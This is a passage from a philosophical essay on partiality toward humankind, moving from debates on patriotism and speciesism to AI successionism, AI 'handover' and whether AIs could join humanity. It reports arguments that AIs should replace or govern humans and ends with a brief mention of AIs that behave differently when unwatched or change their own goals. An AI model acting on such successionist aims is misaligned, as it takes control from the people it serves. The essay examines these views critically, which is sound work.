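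They also seem undecided about how strong this partiality is. In the case of the fire, they treat it as a tie-breaker when the claims of persons do not settle whom to save. But they then suggest that we might be permitted to save humanity instead of an objectively more valuable alien civilisation, just as people may sometimes put their families first. A tie-breaker could not justify that choice, because the two civilisations are not equally valuable.

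They conclude only that partiality gives people a reason to refuse sudden enhancement into beings who are no longer human. It is not a reason to refuse longer lives, which would preserve much of what we value in being human. It also does not rule out very large changes if they come gradually enough, because each generation would still share a history with the next. If some enhancement were needed to keep persons safe, their safety would normally outweigh this partiality.

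Another of their points may matter more for AI, which they do not discuss. Weak reasons can be enough when we are choosing whom to create. A being is not harmed by never coming into existence, so declining to create "posthumans" deprives no one of anything. The same should hold for an AI population that has not been built. Even a mild partiality for humankind could then be a good reason not to build one that would displace us. But if such AIs already existed and were persons, they would have claims that a mild partiality could not override.

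### Setiya's humanism

The philosopher Kieran Setiya claims more for species membership. In *Humanism* (2019), he argues that human beings give us a reason for concern that other animals do not, and that they have rights against us that no other animal has. On this view, a person's worth does not depend on being able to reason, so people born with severe cognitive disabilities have the same worth as everyone else.

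Setiya therefore disagrees with Pugh and colleagues on substance. By their reasoning, a rescuer should presumably save the extraterrestrial from the fire before a girl whose disability had left her without the capacities of a person, and partiality would be the only consideration in the girl's favor. For Setiya, being human is ethically relevant in its own right, and the girl has the same rights as other human beings. A rescuer who abandons her out of indifference to humankind has been disloyal to the species, but if the girl had a right to be rescued, the rescuer has also wronged her in particular.

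Setiya compares humans with other animals, so it does not follow that a Martian or an AI able to reason would lack such rights. It is also not obvious that a Martian would have to respect the girl's rights. As with Scanlon's two answers, this depends on whether her rights come from her tie to other humans or from a moral status that being human gives her.

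## The cosmopolitan and individualist case against group loyalty

Hurka, Miller and Williams all think the tie between compatriots, or between human beings, might justify partiality. Cosmopolitans doubt that shared nationality can justify it, and think a foreigner's need matters just as much as a compatriot's. McMahan makes a similar case against loyalty to the species, but cosmopolitans need not agree with him, because many of them oppose national loyalty by appealing to the humanity that all people share.

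### Patriotism and racism

Tolstoy thought patriotism immoral because it requires people to promote their own country's interests at the expense of every other country, by war if necessary. The political theorist George Kateb calls patriotism a readiness to die and kill for an abstraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Kateb that a community can be real even if most of its members never meet, but it takes the moral objection more seriously.

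Gomberg (1990), in *Patriotism is like racism*, makes that complaint most bluntly. He starts from moral universalism, which requires people to act on principles that give equal consideration to everyone their actions might affect. He argues that patriots violate it by favouring their fellow citizens, just as racists do by favouring people of their own race.

Stated that briefly, the argument would also condemn parents for favouring their own children. Townhall's hostile column *Can the “Very Liberal” Celebrate Independence Day?* reports a better argument from Gomberg, about inequality. A business owner in a big American city hires his old school friends, who belong to his own ethnic group because the schools were segregated. If he is white, the jobs go to people who already had better access to capital, and poor black neighbourhoods stay poor, even if he dislikes nobody. Patriotism has the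 same effect between countries, where the gaps in income are much larger. A rich nation that favours its own citizens over people from poor nations helps to keep those people poor.

Nathanson, the defender of moderate patriotism, replied that racists look down on other races, and that racial loyalty without this attitude can be permissible. His example is Martin Luther King, who felt special concern for black Americans and also believed in justice for everyone. Cynthia Townley, in *Patriotism: Problems at Home*, doubts that loyalty to a group explains King's concern. Someone who marries into a black family may see the same injustices and fight them just as hard, because she too is close to people who suffer from them. Townley also thinks the unequal positions of different races make moderate racial loyalty harder to defend.

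Nathanson's reply doesn't help the business owner, whose attitudes may be faultless. But Gomberg's example shows a problem only with loyalty among people who are already better off. A Haitian doctor who turns down a job in Miami because Haiti needs her is partial to her compatriots, and she makes the world slightly more equal. So the argument counts against patriotism in rich countries much more than in poor ones. Humans are clearly in the rich country's position relative to farm animals, but it is much less clear whether they would be in the rich or the poor country's position relative to an AI population.

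The columnist Jack Kerwick objects that Gomberg does not condemn love of family, even though families also preserve racial inequality, since most people marry within their own race. Gomberg could answer that parents do something for children that nobody else could do as well. It is much less obvious that compatriots do anything similar for one another.

### Goodin's lifeguard

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) begins with ways states must treat foreigners better than their own citizens. Under a long-standing rule of international law, a government may conscript its citizens but not resident foreigners. It may let factory fumes damage its own citizens' property but not property across the border. When Goodin wrote, American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million. Goodin says that if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and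 contaminated Canada, international law would not have let the United States hold Canadians to that cap.

These cases are a problem for the view that shared nationality simply strengthens the duties people owe to everyone. If it did, a state would have to take special care not to harm its own citizens. Instead it owes them more help, but may also impose more burdens on them. One explanation is that a country is a club for mutual benefit, whose members accept the burdens because they gain overall. But such a club would admit every foreign worker who contributed more than she received, and would expel citizens born with disabilities so severe that they could never contribute as much as they received. Countries often exclude such workers, and they keep the disabled citizens, which Goodin thinks most of us are glad about.

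Goodin's own explanation is that everyone has duties to everyone else, and people carry them out better if they divide the work. If a hundred bathers swam out to save one drowning man, they would get in one another's way, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. A hospital assigns each patient to a particular doctor for a similar reason. Goodin thinks that states are responsible for their citizens in the same way, and that citizenship is "merely a device for fixing special responsibility". On his view, a Dane helps other Danes first because that is her share of the duties everyone has to everyone else.

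This arrangement works only if everyone has a capable protector. Goodin compares refugees to a hospital patient left off every doctor's list by a clerical error. The whole staff is responsible for her, and no doctor may press the claims of his own patients so hard that she gets nothing. If a poor state has many people to look after and few resources, richer states should help it, or the responsibilities should be divided differently. Goodin concludes that in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often, and perhaps usually, wrong.

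Goodin considers an objection about well-off Swedes, who know that the welfare state will feed their children if they do not. His view seems to imply that they should send all the family's food to starving people in Africa. He answers that their duty is partly to campaign for their country to help, and not necessarily to do everything themselves. That keeps the children fed, but it still treats feeding them as a task that someone happened to assign to their parents. A lifeguard shouldn't mind if a colleague makes the rescue, but most parents would mind a great deal if the state brought up their children, and some patriots feel a little like this about their country. Goodin can explain why it is useful for patriots to look after their compatriots, but not why they should care about doing it themselves.

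His legal examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. When fumes from Detroit reach Ontario, Canadians have a government that can complain to Washington, whereas people in Detroit can complain only to the government that allowed the fumes. The rules may reflect which victims have another government to complain on their behalf, rather than what anyone thinks the victims deserve.

Someone could also defend loyalty to humankind as a division of labour, since human beings usually understand what other human beings need. But Goodin's account makes anyone without a protector everyone's responsibility, and a sow in a farrowing crate has no protector except the farmer who profits from her. *Simian Sovereignty* (Goodin, Pateman and Pateman, 1997) later discussed a proposal to give the great apes an autonomous territory under international protection. Goodin's 1988 article deals only with people,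 but by its reasoning AIs that had interests and no one to speak for them would be everyone's responsibility, as refugees are.

### Nussbaum's circles

In Rabindranath Tagore's novel *The Home and the World*, the landlord Nikhil says he is willing to serve his country but reserves his worship for what is right. His wife, Bimala, finds this dull compared with the speeches of his nationalist friend, and learns too late that her husband was the better man. In *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, Nussbaum (1994) takes Nikhil's side against the philosopher Richard Rorty, who had urged the American left to take more pride in their country.

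Rorty wanted a shared national identity to bring Americans together across their ethnic and religious differences. Nussbaum asks why the values behind this aim should stop applying at the border. Americans are supposed to treat a woman from China as one of their fellows as soon as she lives in the United States, but moving there changed nothing important about her. If people may put their country first, even though they were born there by accident, it is hard to tell their neighbours not to put their religion or caste first. Nussbaum thinks Tagore foresaw that people who begin by calling themselves Indians first would soon call themselves Hindus first, and then upper-caste landlords first.

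Nussbaum doesn't ask anyone to give up narrower attachments. The Stoics pictured each person at the centre of a series of circles, with family in the nearest, then neighbours, city and country, and all of humanity in the outermost. Hierocles, a Stoic of the first or second century, said our task is to draw the circles towards the centre. Nussbaum thinks parents may still give their own children far more care than other people's, because children in general do better that way. Like Goodin, she thinks the best justification for special care is that it is good for everyone.

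Townley objects that the circles make each group look more uniform than it is and hide how groups overlap. The family dog, for example, belongs in one of the nearest circles but falls outside the outermost one.

Nussbaum's question to Rorty also applies to the outermost circle, humanity as a whole. If good values should not stop at a country's border, we need a reason to stop them at the edge of our species. The Stoics she follows suggest one when they say that we owe our first allegiance to the "reason and moral capacity" in humanity. But that standard could include intelligent aliens and exclude newborn babies, who have not yet developed either capacity. The essay refers only to human beings and does not discuss such cases.

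Nussbaum's later work does discuss animals. *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* (Grau, 2015) quotes a 2004 essay in which she judges whether a creature has decent opportunities to flourish by the norm for its species. In that essay, species helps determine what an animal needs, but being non-human does not exclude it from justice. Nussbaum also became friendlier to love of country, and *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism* (2008) defends a version of it.

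### Patriotism after justice

Kok-Chor Tan is a cosmopolitan, but he thinks patriotism is acceptable once global justice is secure. A father may spend his wages on piano lessons for his daughter if the money is his, but not if he owes it to the plumber. Similarly, Danes may favour Danes with whatever Denmark has left once other countries have their fair share.

This explains what is troubling about Gomberg's business owner. Hiring old friends would be fairly harmless in a city where everyone had gone to good schools and could borrow money, so the problem is mainly the city's unequal access to schooling and credit. The same point means Tan allows patriots in rich countries much less partiality than he seems to, because almost no cosmopolitan thinks the present distribution is just.

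If we extended the compromise to humankind, people could favour human beings once other creatures had what justice requires. How much room this would leave for loyalty depends on what humans owe to animals, and perhaps to AIs. If pigs have strong claims, humans have long been keeping for themselves what they owe to pigs.

### Common humanity or something wider

Cosmopolitans differ in how they describe the group whose members count equally. Richard Arneson's *Is Patriotism Immoral?* describes cosmopolitanism as the view that our duties toward people are based on our common humanity. William Galston, who defends patriotism, defines cosmopolitanism in Brookings' *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* as primary allegiance to the community of human beings as such. In *Nationalist Criticisms of Cosmopolitan Justice*, Miklós (2009) describes the cosmopolitan outlook as holding that only individual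 human beings have ultimate value and that no one may give them different weights because of their race, sex or ethnicity. Gomberg's principle gives equal consideration to all people.

A cosmopolitanism of common humanity, taken literally, replaces many small loyalties with one large one. A critic could ask Miklós why species should determine whether an individual counts at all if race must not affect how much she counts. But these writers were arguing about nations, and "human beings" was their ordinary way to say "everyone". We can't infer from their wording what they would say about an AI that could reason and suffer. Tan's definition, in *Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* (2005), is less restrictive, since it makes individuals the ultimate units of moral worth without requiring them to be human.

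In *Human Rights and Animal Rights* (2013), an exchange with the writer Kenan Malik, Singer gives equal consideration to the interests of every being that can feel pleasure or pain, including all vertebrates and many invertebrates. He was attracted to starting with basic rights for the great apes, who grieve for one another, form political coalitions and lie when people teach them sign language. Cavalieri, in *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project*, asks whether the idea of equality behind human rights can allow people to discriminate against the interests of other animals.

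Singer's principle depends on the capacity to suffer, so it includes hens, which don't form political coalitions. His list of what apes can do may still persuade people who are unmoved by pain. Whether moral standing rests on suffering or on such abilities would matter a great deal for AI. An AI that planned and bargained but felt nothing would have no interests on Singer's principle, but a cosmopolitan who respected reason and moral capacity might have to count it as an equal.

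People who reject the boundary around the species still disagree about other boundaries. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, argue that animals too should belong to bounded communities, while other defenders of animal rights think boundaries matter much less. Donaldson and Kymlicka regard domesticated animals as fellow citizens of the people they live among, and wild animals as having territories of their own. A dog in Toronto could then have a claim to medical care that a wolf in the Yukon lacks, although both can suffer.

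### McMahan on sharing a species

McMahan accepts a form of moral individualism that leaves room for special relations, so he can't dismiss loyalty to the species merely because it is partial. He holds that our basic reasons not to kill or harm someone come from her own properties, such as her psychological capacities, and that a special relation can add only agent-relative reasons. He then asks what kind of relation members of the same species have to one another.

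McMahan concludes that the relation between fellow human beings is purely biological, a matter of ancestry, genes or the capacity to interbreed. It is not close or personal, like the relation between parent and child. Nor does it consist in shared values, as membership of a culture does, because human beings with the most severe cognitive impairments cannot share our values any more than animals can. Because the relation is purely biological, it resembles belonging to the same race, which hardly any of his intended readers think is a good basis for loyalty. He finds it hard to see how such a relation could matter in itself.

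Even if the relation did matter, his Martian example shows that it would give a reason only to human beings, so it could not give all humans a higher moral status than animals.

It doesn't follow from newborns' lack of shared values that being human is purely biological. Newborn Danes don't share any values with other Danes either, and nobody concludes that being Danish is purely biological. A group can have a common life even if some of its members take no part in it. McMahan's account of national duties relies on cooperation and gratitude, but he does not consider here whether those could also connect human beings.

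That is a good objection to deriving moral status from a relation, but it does little to show that loyalty is unjustified. A mother's tie to her son gives a stranger no reason to prefer him, and we do not think less of the tie because of that.

McMahan's memoir *Bernard Williams* raises a more serious difficulty for *The Human Prejudice*, in which he had expected to find a good argument for eating meat and was disappointed. He argues that relationships affect our duty to help people far more than our duty not to harm them. A parent has a much stronger reason to help her own child than to help a stranger, but it would be absurd to think that her reason not to kill someone would be much weaker if he turned out to be a stranger and not her son.

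If that is right, even a strong tie between human beings would only allow us to rescue one another first, not to kill pigs for bacon or to harm AIs if they had interests. McMahan also thinks the tie is weak, because we have hardly more reason to help a stranger from our own country than one from abroad. He places shared species at the opposite end of the scale from parenthood.

Harming would sometimes be hard to distinguish from failing to help. Suppose a city diverts electricity to its hospitals during a power shortage from a data centre that runs AIs with interests. We could say the city harms the AIs by cutting off their power, or that it just stops helping them.

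### What loyalty to humans does to animals

Partiality can be useful even when the relation behind it has no importance of its own. McMahan grants that fellow feeling for other humans leads people to look after those with severe cognitive impairments. But he thinks it also makes them insensitive to animals, and he draws a parallel with nationalism to show how much harm that can do. In the former Yugoslavia, people strengthened the bonds within their own nation by despising the others, which led to atrocities on an enormous scale. People do not usually hate pigs, but indifference is enough to keep factory farms in business when people also have something to gain. Since far more animals suffer than impaired humans benefit, McMahan concludes that the bad effects greatly outweigh the good.

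McMahan counts only some of the benefits of fellow feeling for human beings. It may also lead people to send money after an earthquake on another continent, or to treat a wounded enemy. These benefits belong in the total, though they might not change the result, because farmers slaughter tens of billions of animals a year.

It is harder to know how much of the suffering comes from loyalty to humankind. Many people who eat pigs would be horrified to eat a dog, though neither animal is human. Taste and price are probably bigger causes of the suffering, and someone who stopped feeling anything special for humans might keep eating pigs and only become less kind to other people. Grau, who defends a preference for humans, says that this preference does not justify most of the harm people do to animals, and suspects that McMahan has misjudged its overall effect.

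### Grau's reply

McMahan wrote that being human does not engage our pride as nationality does. Grau replies, as he did to Savulescu, by separating the richer everyday idea of a human being from the biologist's concept of a species. According to Grau, an opponent of nationalism says "But we are all human beings!" rather than pointing out that foreigners have the capacities necessary and sufficient for personhood.

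McMahan had already answered philosophers who explain this richer idea as participation in a common life, with its language and culture. He objects that some human beings cannot take part in that life, while some animals take part in much of it. His example is Lupa and Remus, two dogs that the philosopher George Pitcher and his partner more or less adopted, as Pitcher describes in a memoir. The couple loved the dogs like children, all their friends knew them, and Joyce Carol Oates included them in a novel. McMahan also objects that people share a common life to different degrees. He shares less with hunter-gatherers in a remote part of Africa than with his neighbours, so on this view he would have less reason to help them when they are ill, which he finds troubling.

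Grau replies that a person can belong to a kind whose members typically share such a life even if she never shares it herself. He thinks our judgements about misfortune show that belonging to the kind matters. A child whose mind will never develop beyond a dog's seems terribly unfortunate, but a dog with the same abilities does not. McMahan prefers to judge each individual's fortune by what its own nature makes possible, and by that standard the child may not be unfortunate.

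McMahan tests the common view by imagining a chimpanzee whom scientists make as intelligent as a ten-year-old child. The chimpanzee then loses these abilities and lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. If a ten-year-old child lost the same abilities, we would call her condition tragic, and McMahan thinks that either both are unfortunate or neither is. Grau thinks that both have lost something, but only the child has fallen below what is normal for her kind. He adds that McMahan lets people judge how fortunate they are by comparison with their nation, social class or peers, so it is odd to rule out comparison with their species.

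Grau is probably right about misfortune, but this gives little support to loyalty. A Martian doctor who had read a textbook on child development could see that the child was worse off than the dog. If that is a reason to help the child, it is agent-neutral, so the Martian has it too. Grau himself distinguishes questions about deprivation from questions about moral status.

People often say "We are all human beings" to include someone, which shows that the idea of shared humanity moves them. The phrase covers everyone in a quarrel between nations, but it would leave out one side if that side consisted of AIs that were persons. McMahan observes that many earlier societies saw no more reason to respect the corpses of people from other tribes than those of animals. Those societies also had a rich idea of their own people, but it did not help them see that they were wrong to exclude other tribes.

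Grau's view is also harder to separate from biology than he suggests. If taking part in a common life is what matters, people do so to different degrees, and Lupa and Remus did so more than some human beings can. If belonging to the kind is enough, even for someone who will never take part, then the child seems to belong because she has human parents, and Grau still has to explain why her parentage should matter so much to people otherwise unrelated to her.

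## Who loyalty to humankind is owed to, and whether AIs could be included

Grau and McMahan disagree about whether being human matters, but it is clear enough in their dispute who the human beings are. It is less clear what someone loyal to humankind wants to protect: the people now alive, the species and its descendants, or human culture and values. AI successors would force her to choose among these, and people who argue about such successors are often defending different ones.

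The best-known argument on the subject took place at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) says he can imagine some futures in which he would side with Page and others in which he would side with Musk.

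### A replacement without victims

Suppose that over the next three centuries AIs become so helpful, and such good company, that fewer and fewer people have children, though nobody forbids or discourages it. AIs gradually take over the hospitals, orchestras and parliaments. The last human dies peacefully in old age, accompanied by friends of fifty years who are all AIs. These AIs, whose interests count morally, go on playing Bach, arguing about philosophy and looking after the cemeteries.

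Alexander's own hopeful story is similar. AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember us fondly, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they preferred sexbots to real relationships. In his gloomy story, a machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Almost nobody wants that, so we can't learn much from it about what people are loyal to.

Alexander's example of a hostile alien fleet has the same limitation as Williams's. Alexander bets that even Page would support the human side, and thinks our basic rights are reason enough to resist. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace us by force. The people in the Lisbon story keep all their rights, so anyone who still minds how it ends must have a reason other than the violation of those rights.

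### The people now alive

Someone loyal only to the people now alive would have little reason to object if humankind died out after those people had lived out their lives in comfort. This would be bad only for those it disappointed, such as people who longed for grandchildren. Her loyalty doesn't cover a baby born in 2090 or an AI built that year, so it gives her no reason to prefer the baby. She could extend it to each new generation as it arrives, but she would still have no reason to make sure that another generation follows.

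Matthew Barnett, in *A reflection on the posts I have written*, reaches similar conclusions but argues more from utilitarian premises than from loyalty. He suspects that people who put the survival of the species first are biased against artificial beings. He does not want AIs to replace anyone by force, and says it would be a devastating tragedy if every human died. But he counts that tragedy as the loss of eight billion lives, not of everything valuable in the future, because a civilisation of AIs could carry on.

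Whether loyalty to humankind is owed to the species or to people now living affects AI policy now. Barnett argues that if a pause in AI development delayed medical discoveries by ten years, it could contribute to the early deaths of about a billion people. *The standard case for delaying AI* criticises the view that lowering the risk of extinction vastly outweighs any such harm to people now living. Someone loyal to the species might accept the delay, but the people who died waiting for a cure would also be human, so supporters and opponents of a pause could each accuse the other of disloyalty to humankind.

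### The species and its descendants

Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Why I am not a successionist*, would strongly object to the Lisbon ending. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans, but says people who ask for one have missed the point. She prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she does not want humanity to make room for better beings either.

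Her loyalty isn't to *Homo sapiens* as a biologist would define it. She accepts very gradual change, like the change from our ape ancestors to us, if each generation endorses the next and gives rise to it. She might even accept such change at enormous speed among people uploaded to a computer, so long as every generation along the way really lived. But she rejects cases like one in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

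The llama example makes Panickssery's case look easier than it is. The llamas were only ever food to the chimpanzees, whereas AIs would be more like creatures that the chimpanzees had built and taught to talk. Sterilising someone without her consent also wrongs her, however gently it is done, and nobody in the Lisbon story is sterilised without consent. Panickssery could object to that story only because our line has ended. She says she would prefer a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if more slowly and with less total well-being.

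Panickssery says that biology hardwired this preference into her. A commenter replied that biology had also given them a preference for hurting opponents, which they worked hard to suppress. So the origin of her preference can't justify it, and her case depends on the comparison with family. She adds in the comments that telling other people to prefer her family to theirs would be odd, but most people would like to keep the right to prefer their own. This resembles McMahan's universalist nationalism, and AIs that cared about their own kind could claim the same right.

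Loyalty to our descendants need not require people to have children. A South Korean patriot can worry about her country's very low birth rate without thinking that any childless Korean has wronged her. She can campaign for cheaper housing and shorter working hours. In the Lisbon story, a person loyal to the species could do the same, and could also object to companies that sold AI companions designed to take the place of a spouse.

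### Human culture and values

The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, want humanity to survive, but propose artificial successors in case it doesn't. If a slow catastrophe such as climate change or an incurable virus threatened to kill everyone, people could build humanoid robots that learned our most important characteristics by imitation. Lavazza and Vilaça think these successors should be at least conscious or rational. They also suggest that robots could preserve human knowledge and skills as our gift to any extraterrestrials who arrived later, even if the robots felt nothing.

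Lavazza and Vilaça see such successors as a last resort. Someone loyal only to human culture could regard the Lisbon ending as a success. If the AIs stopped playing Bach because they had written music they liked better, she would have to decide whether the tradition had ended or continued in a new form. Panickssery would not need to decide this, because the musicians would not be our descendants in either case.

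Alexander's conditions for accepting successors are more general. He hopes they would be conscious, exist as distinct individuals and care about art, science and philosophy, and he warns that intelligence doesn't guarantee any of this. But aliens who had never heard of us could meet them all. Someone who would be just as happy for those aliens to inherit the Earth is devoted to consciousness and art, much as Durkheim was devoted to civilisation. Her devotion may be justified, but it isn't loyalty to humankind.

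### The case for succession

Many successionists appeal to values like these. In September 2025, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave, since this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it like a torch. If AIs could carry it much further, he sees no reason to tie our moral hopes to human biology forever.

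Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, goes further and argues that morality requires succession. He thinks people become moral when they grasp that others have hopes and fears like their own, and so matter in the same way. Everyone has a duty to get better at this. But evolution gave us strong preferences for our kin and our group, which he blames for much child abuse and racism, and he doubts education can do much about them. Machines would lack that evolutionary past. If we could give them sympathy, they could keep what is great about us and leave out what is bad. Dietrich concludes that we should build them and then bring about our own extinction, because by then our existence would be pointless at best.

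Dietrich condemns the preference that Panickssery defends, and he is right that it does a lot of harm. But it does not follow that better machines should replace us. If others matter as we do, those others include people who want to go on living and have grandchildren. If machines were better than us, that might be a reason to take their advice or let them run the prisons. A machine with the sympathy Dietrich describes would presumably not think that humans had to be useful to deserve their place.

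*Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more simply that you and your lineage are allowed to go on living and holding power even if somebody "proves" that something else would be better.

 That seems right about living. It is less convincing about power, since nobody has a right to govern others just because their ancestors did.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems through reward), talks more about pride than duty. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he describes how dust formed stars, stars formed planets and planets gave rise to life. Living things replicate without understanding how they themselves work, just as parents can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Humans are now starting to produce beings by design, and he thinks we should be proud of our part in this. He is open to change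 because he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad", and he warns against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. He also wants any change to be voluntary, as it is in the Lisbon story and would not be in a hostile takeover.

Sutton says we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them as strangers. But if they count as our offspring only once we choose to see them that way, being our offspring can't be the reason for that choice. Patel points out that the Nazis were human, and that people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, however close the kinship. So even if AIs were part of humanity, it might not be safe to hand power to them.

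Musk may have changed sides since his quarrel with Page. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes several people who took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. His sentence is compatible with human survival, but it implies that humanity is valuable because it creates superintelligence.

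It is hard to say how many people agree with the successionists. A commenter on Barnett's post reported a survey of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. About 47% disagreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, and 22% agreed. Among those who ranked AI risk as a top priority, slightly more agreed than disagreed. But people who agreed may not be successionists, since someone can expect most future value to come from AIs and still want humans to be around.

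*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionism appeals to people because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and less painful if we see our replacement as heroic or inevitable. That may be true of some people. But evolution explains Panickssery's preference at least as well, and neither explanation shows who is right.

### Survival without control

Some people want humans to survive but would let an AI decide the direction of civilisation. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, calls this "handover" and is dismayed that many people in San Francisco consider it one of the better outcomes. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, recently rejected handover, but Connor Williams (2026) doubts that he was sincere (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*).

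Handing control to AIs could be good for everyone now alive, whose descendants might flourish for millions of years. But someone who thinks of humankind as MacIntyre thought of the nation, as a project that its members carry on, would still feel that much of the project had ended. So loyalty to the species can mean wanting our descendants to exist or wanting them to govern themselves, and the second is much more demanding.

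Other people want humans to turn into something else. When an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, reports that Thiel then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres complains that the word "successionism" distracts from people with such hopes, who also expect our biological species to be replaced. Panickssery would probably judge such a change by how gradual it was and whether each generation endorsed it. Thiel's hesitation is easier to understand if "the human race" can mean either our species or whatever we turn ourselves into.

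### Who "we" are

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks why "we" could not include some AIs. Philosophers who write about risks to humanity already use the word loosely. Toby Ord includes any new kinds of moral agent we might give rise to. Hilary Greaves says it would not in itself be worrying if our successors evolved into a different species. Sauchelli thinks these writers need an account of "us" broad enough to include such descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AIs.

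He compares two theories of what a human person is. According to animalism, each of us is a living organism, so a non-biological AI could never be one of us. Animalists can extend their view to cover organisms of later species that descend from ours, but not machines. Suppose the environment collapsed, and people survived by gradually replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material. Animalists would have to accept the odd conclusion that humanity had died out, even if everyone still remembered their childhood and went to work the next day.

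According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind. Many people think that you would go with your brain if surgeons moved it into another body, which supports this approach. On this view, if a computer could have the right mental states, some AIs might count as some of us, and we might not be extinct in a world with only AIs in it. Sauchelli doubts that today's AIs qualify, because he isn't convinced that non-biological systems can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that AIs might deserve moral recognition, as animals do, even if they were not some of us.

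A person can learn from a theory of what a person is whether she could live on as a computer program, but not who her people are, because groups admit members on quite different grounds. If each of us is a mind, then so is every Martian, but that would not make Martians our people if they came to Earth. Likewise, a stranger is not part of a family just because he is an organism, as its members are.

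Elizabeth Finneron-Burns includes human bodies in her definition of humanity, partly because it may matter to us that the beings who achieve things have human bodies. Sauchelli replies that someone would have to explain why this bodily kinship should matter. Most parents would struggle to explain why it matters that their child is theirs, but they can at least point to their life with the child.

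### Adoption and naturalisation

Perhaps humankind can admit outsiders such as AIs, as families and nations already admit outsiders. A couple can adopt a child who shares none of their recent ancestry, and a country can naturalise an immigrant whose grandparents never set foot there.

Rome shows how much the group that a name refers to can change. In 212, the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all the free inhabitants of the empire. When Constantinople fell in 1453, its people spoke Greek and practised Christianity, which began after Cicero's death, but they still called themselves Romans. A Roman of Cicero's time might have wondered whether his people had survived or other peoples had taken their name.

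Three things would make it more plausible that an AI had joined humankind. The first is an upbringing in human culture, which language models partly have. The second is recognition on both sides. A commenter on Panickssery's post would want to meet any successors first, and to feel the joy that comes from watching a young human play and learn. The third is that humans and AIs expect commitment from one another, as Miller's Swedes do. Affection alone would not be enough, because people also love their dogs.

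The third is a share in common institutions. Barnett wants to give AIs legal rights and a path to peaceful integration, with limits on anyone, human or AI, who threatens violence. AIs that paid taxes and accepted decisions they had voted against would live something like citizens. But legal rights alone don't make someone a member, since a tourist in Denmark has rights without being a Dane.

People have often drawn the boundary of the human too narrowly. Estrada (2020), in *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*, quotes the philosopher Charles Mills's remark that, historically, "most persons are non-persons", because societies refused to recognise them. Estrada fears that policies that sort agents by type and put "humans" first could repeat this exclusion. He also warns that comparing oppressed people with machines can be insensitive, given how slaveholders justified slavery. This history gives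 us a reason to distrust any rule that decides the status of AIs before anyone has examined them. It does not show that AIs are human, because the people those societies excluded already were.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, question whether moral standing should depend on properties such as rationality, sentience or species, and take a relational approach instead. Relations seem to be the right thing to consider when deciding membership. They are a riskier basis for moral standing, because an AI that could suffer might most need protection when nobody had formed a relationship with it.

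### What tells against it

Adopted children and naturalised citizens are already human when they join a family or country, and countries don't naturalise animals. Adoption and naturalisation may therefore only move people between groups within humankind, which AIs are outside. Family dogs are a partial exception because some households treat them as members, but those households still don't expect the dog to help decide where they live.

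It is also unclear who could admit an AI to humankind. A company that builds an AI can't make it a member on everyone else's behalf, just as a hotel owner can't make a long-term guest a citizen. Humankind has no procedure for admitting members, so for now recognition would have to spread from person to person, and it might spread in some countries but not others.

A company's power over its AI creates another difficulty. An immigrant who swears an oath of allegiance could have refused, and her new country can't rewrite her wishes if she regrets it. An AI may say it belongs with us because the company trained it to, and later training could make it say the opposite. Parents shape their children's loyalties too, but the children can reject those loyalties when they grow up.

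Members of a nation also tend to share its fate. If AIs could move to the asteroid belt when conditions on Earth got bad, they would resemble a rich person with several passports, who may be fond of each country but will leave it in a crisis.

Newcomers can be too powerful to refuse. The Roman emperor Nerva was old, childless and struggling to control his own guards when he adopted Trajan, who commanded a large army. Trajan became one of the best emperors, but we can't easily know how free Nerva was to choose anyone else. If people adopted AIs much stronger than themselves, they might not know how free they had been to refuse.

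### What would settle the matter

Some of the questions we need to answer are factual, including whether AIs have interests at all and whether an AI's attachment to people is stable. Researchers could test whether that attachment changes when the AI believes nobody is watching, or when a user argues persuasively that it should side with other AIs. The strongest evidence would come from AIs that were free to leave or to change their own goals and still treated human beings as their people, but giving them that freedom just to find out would be dangerous.

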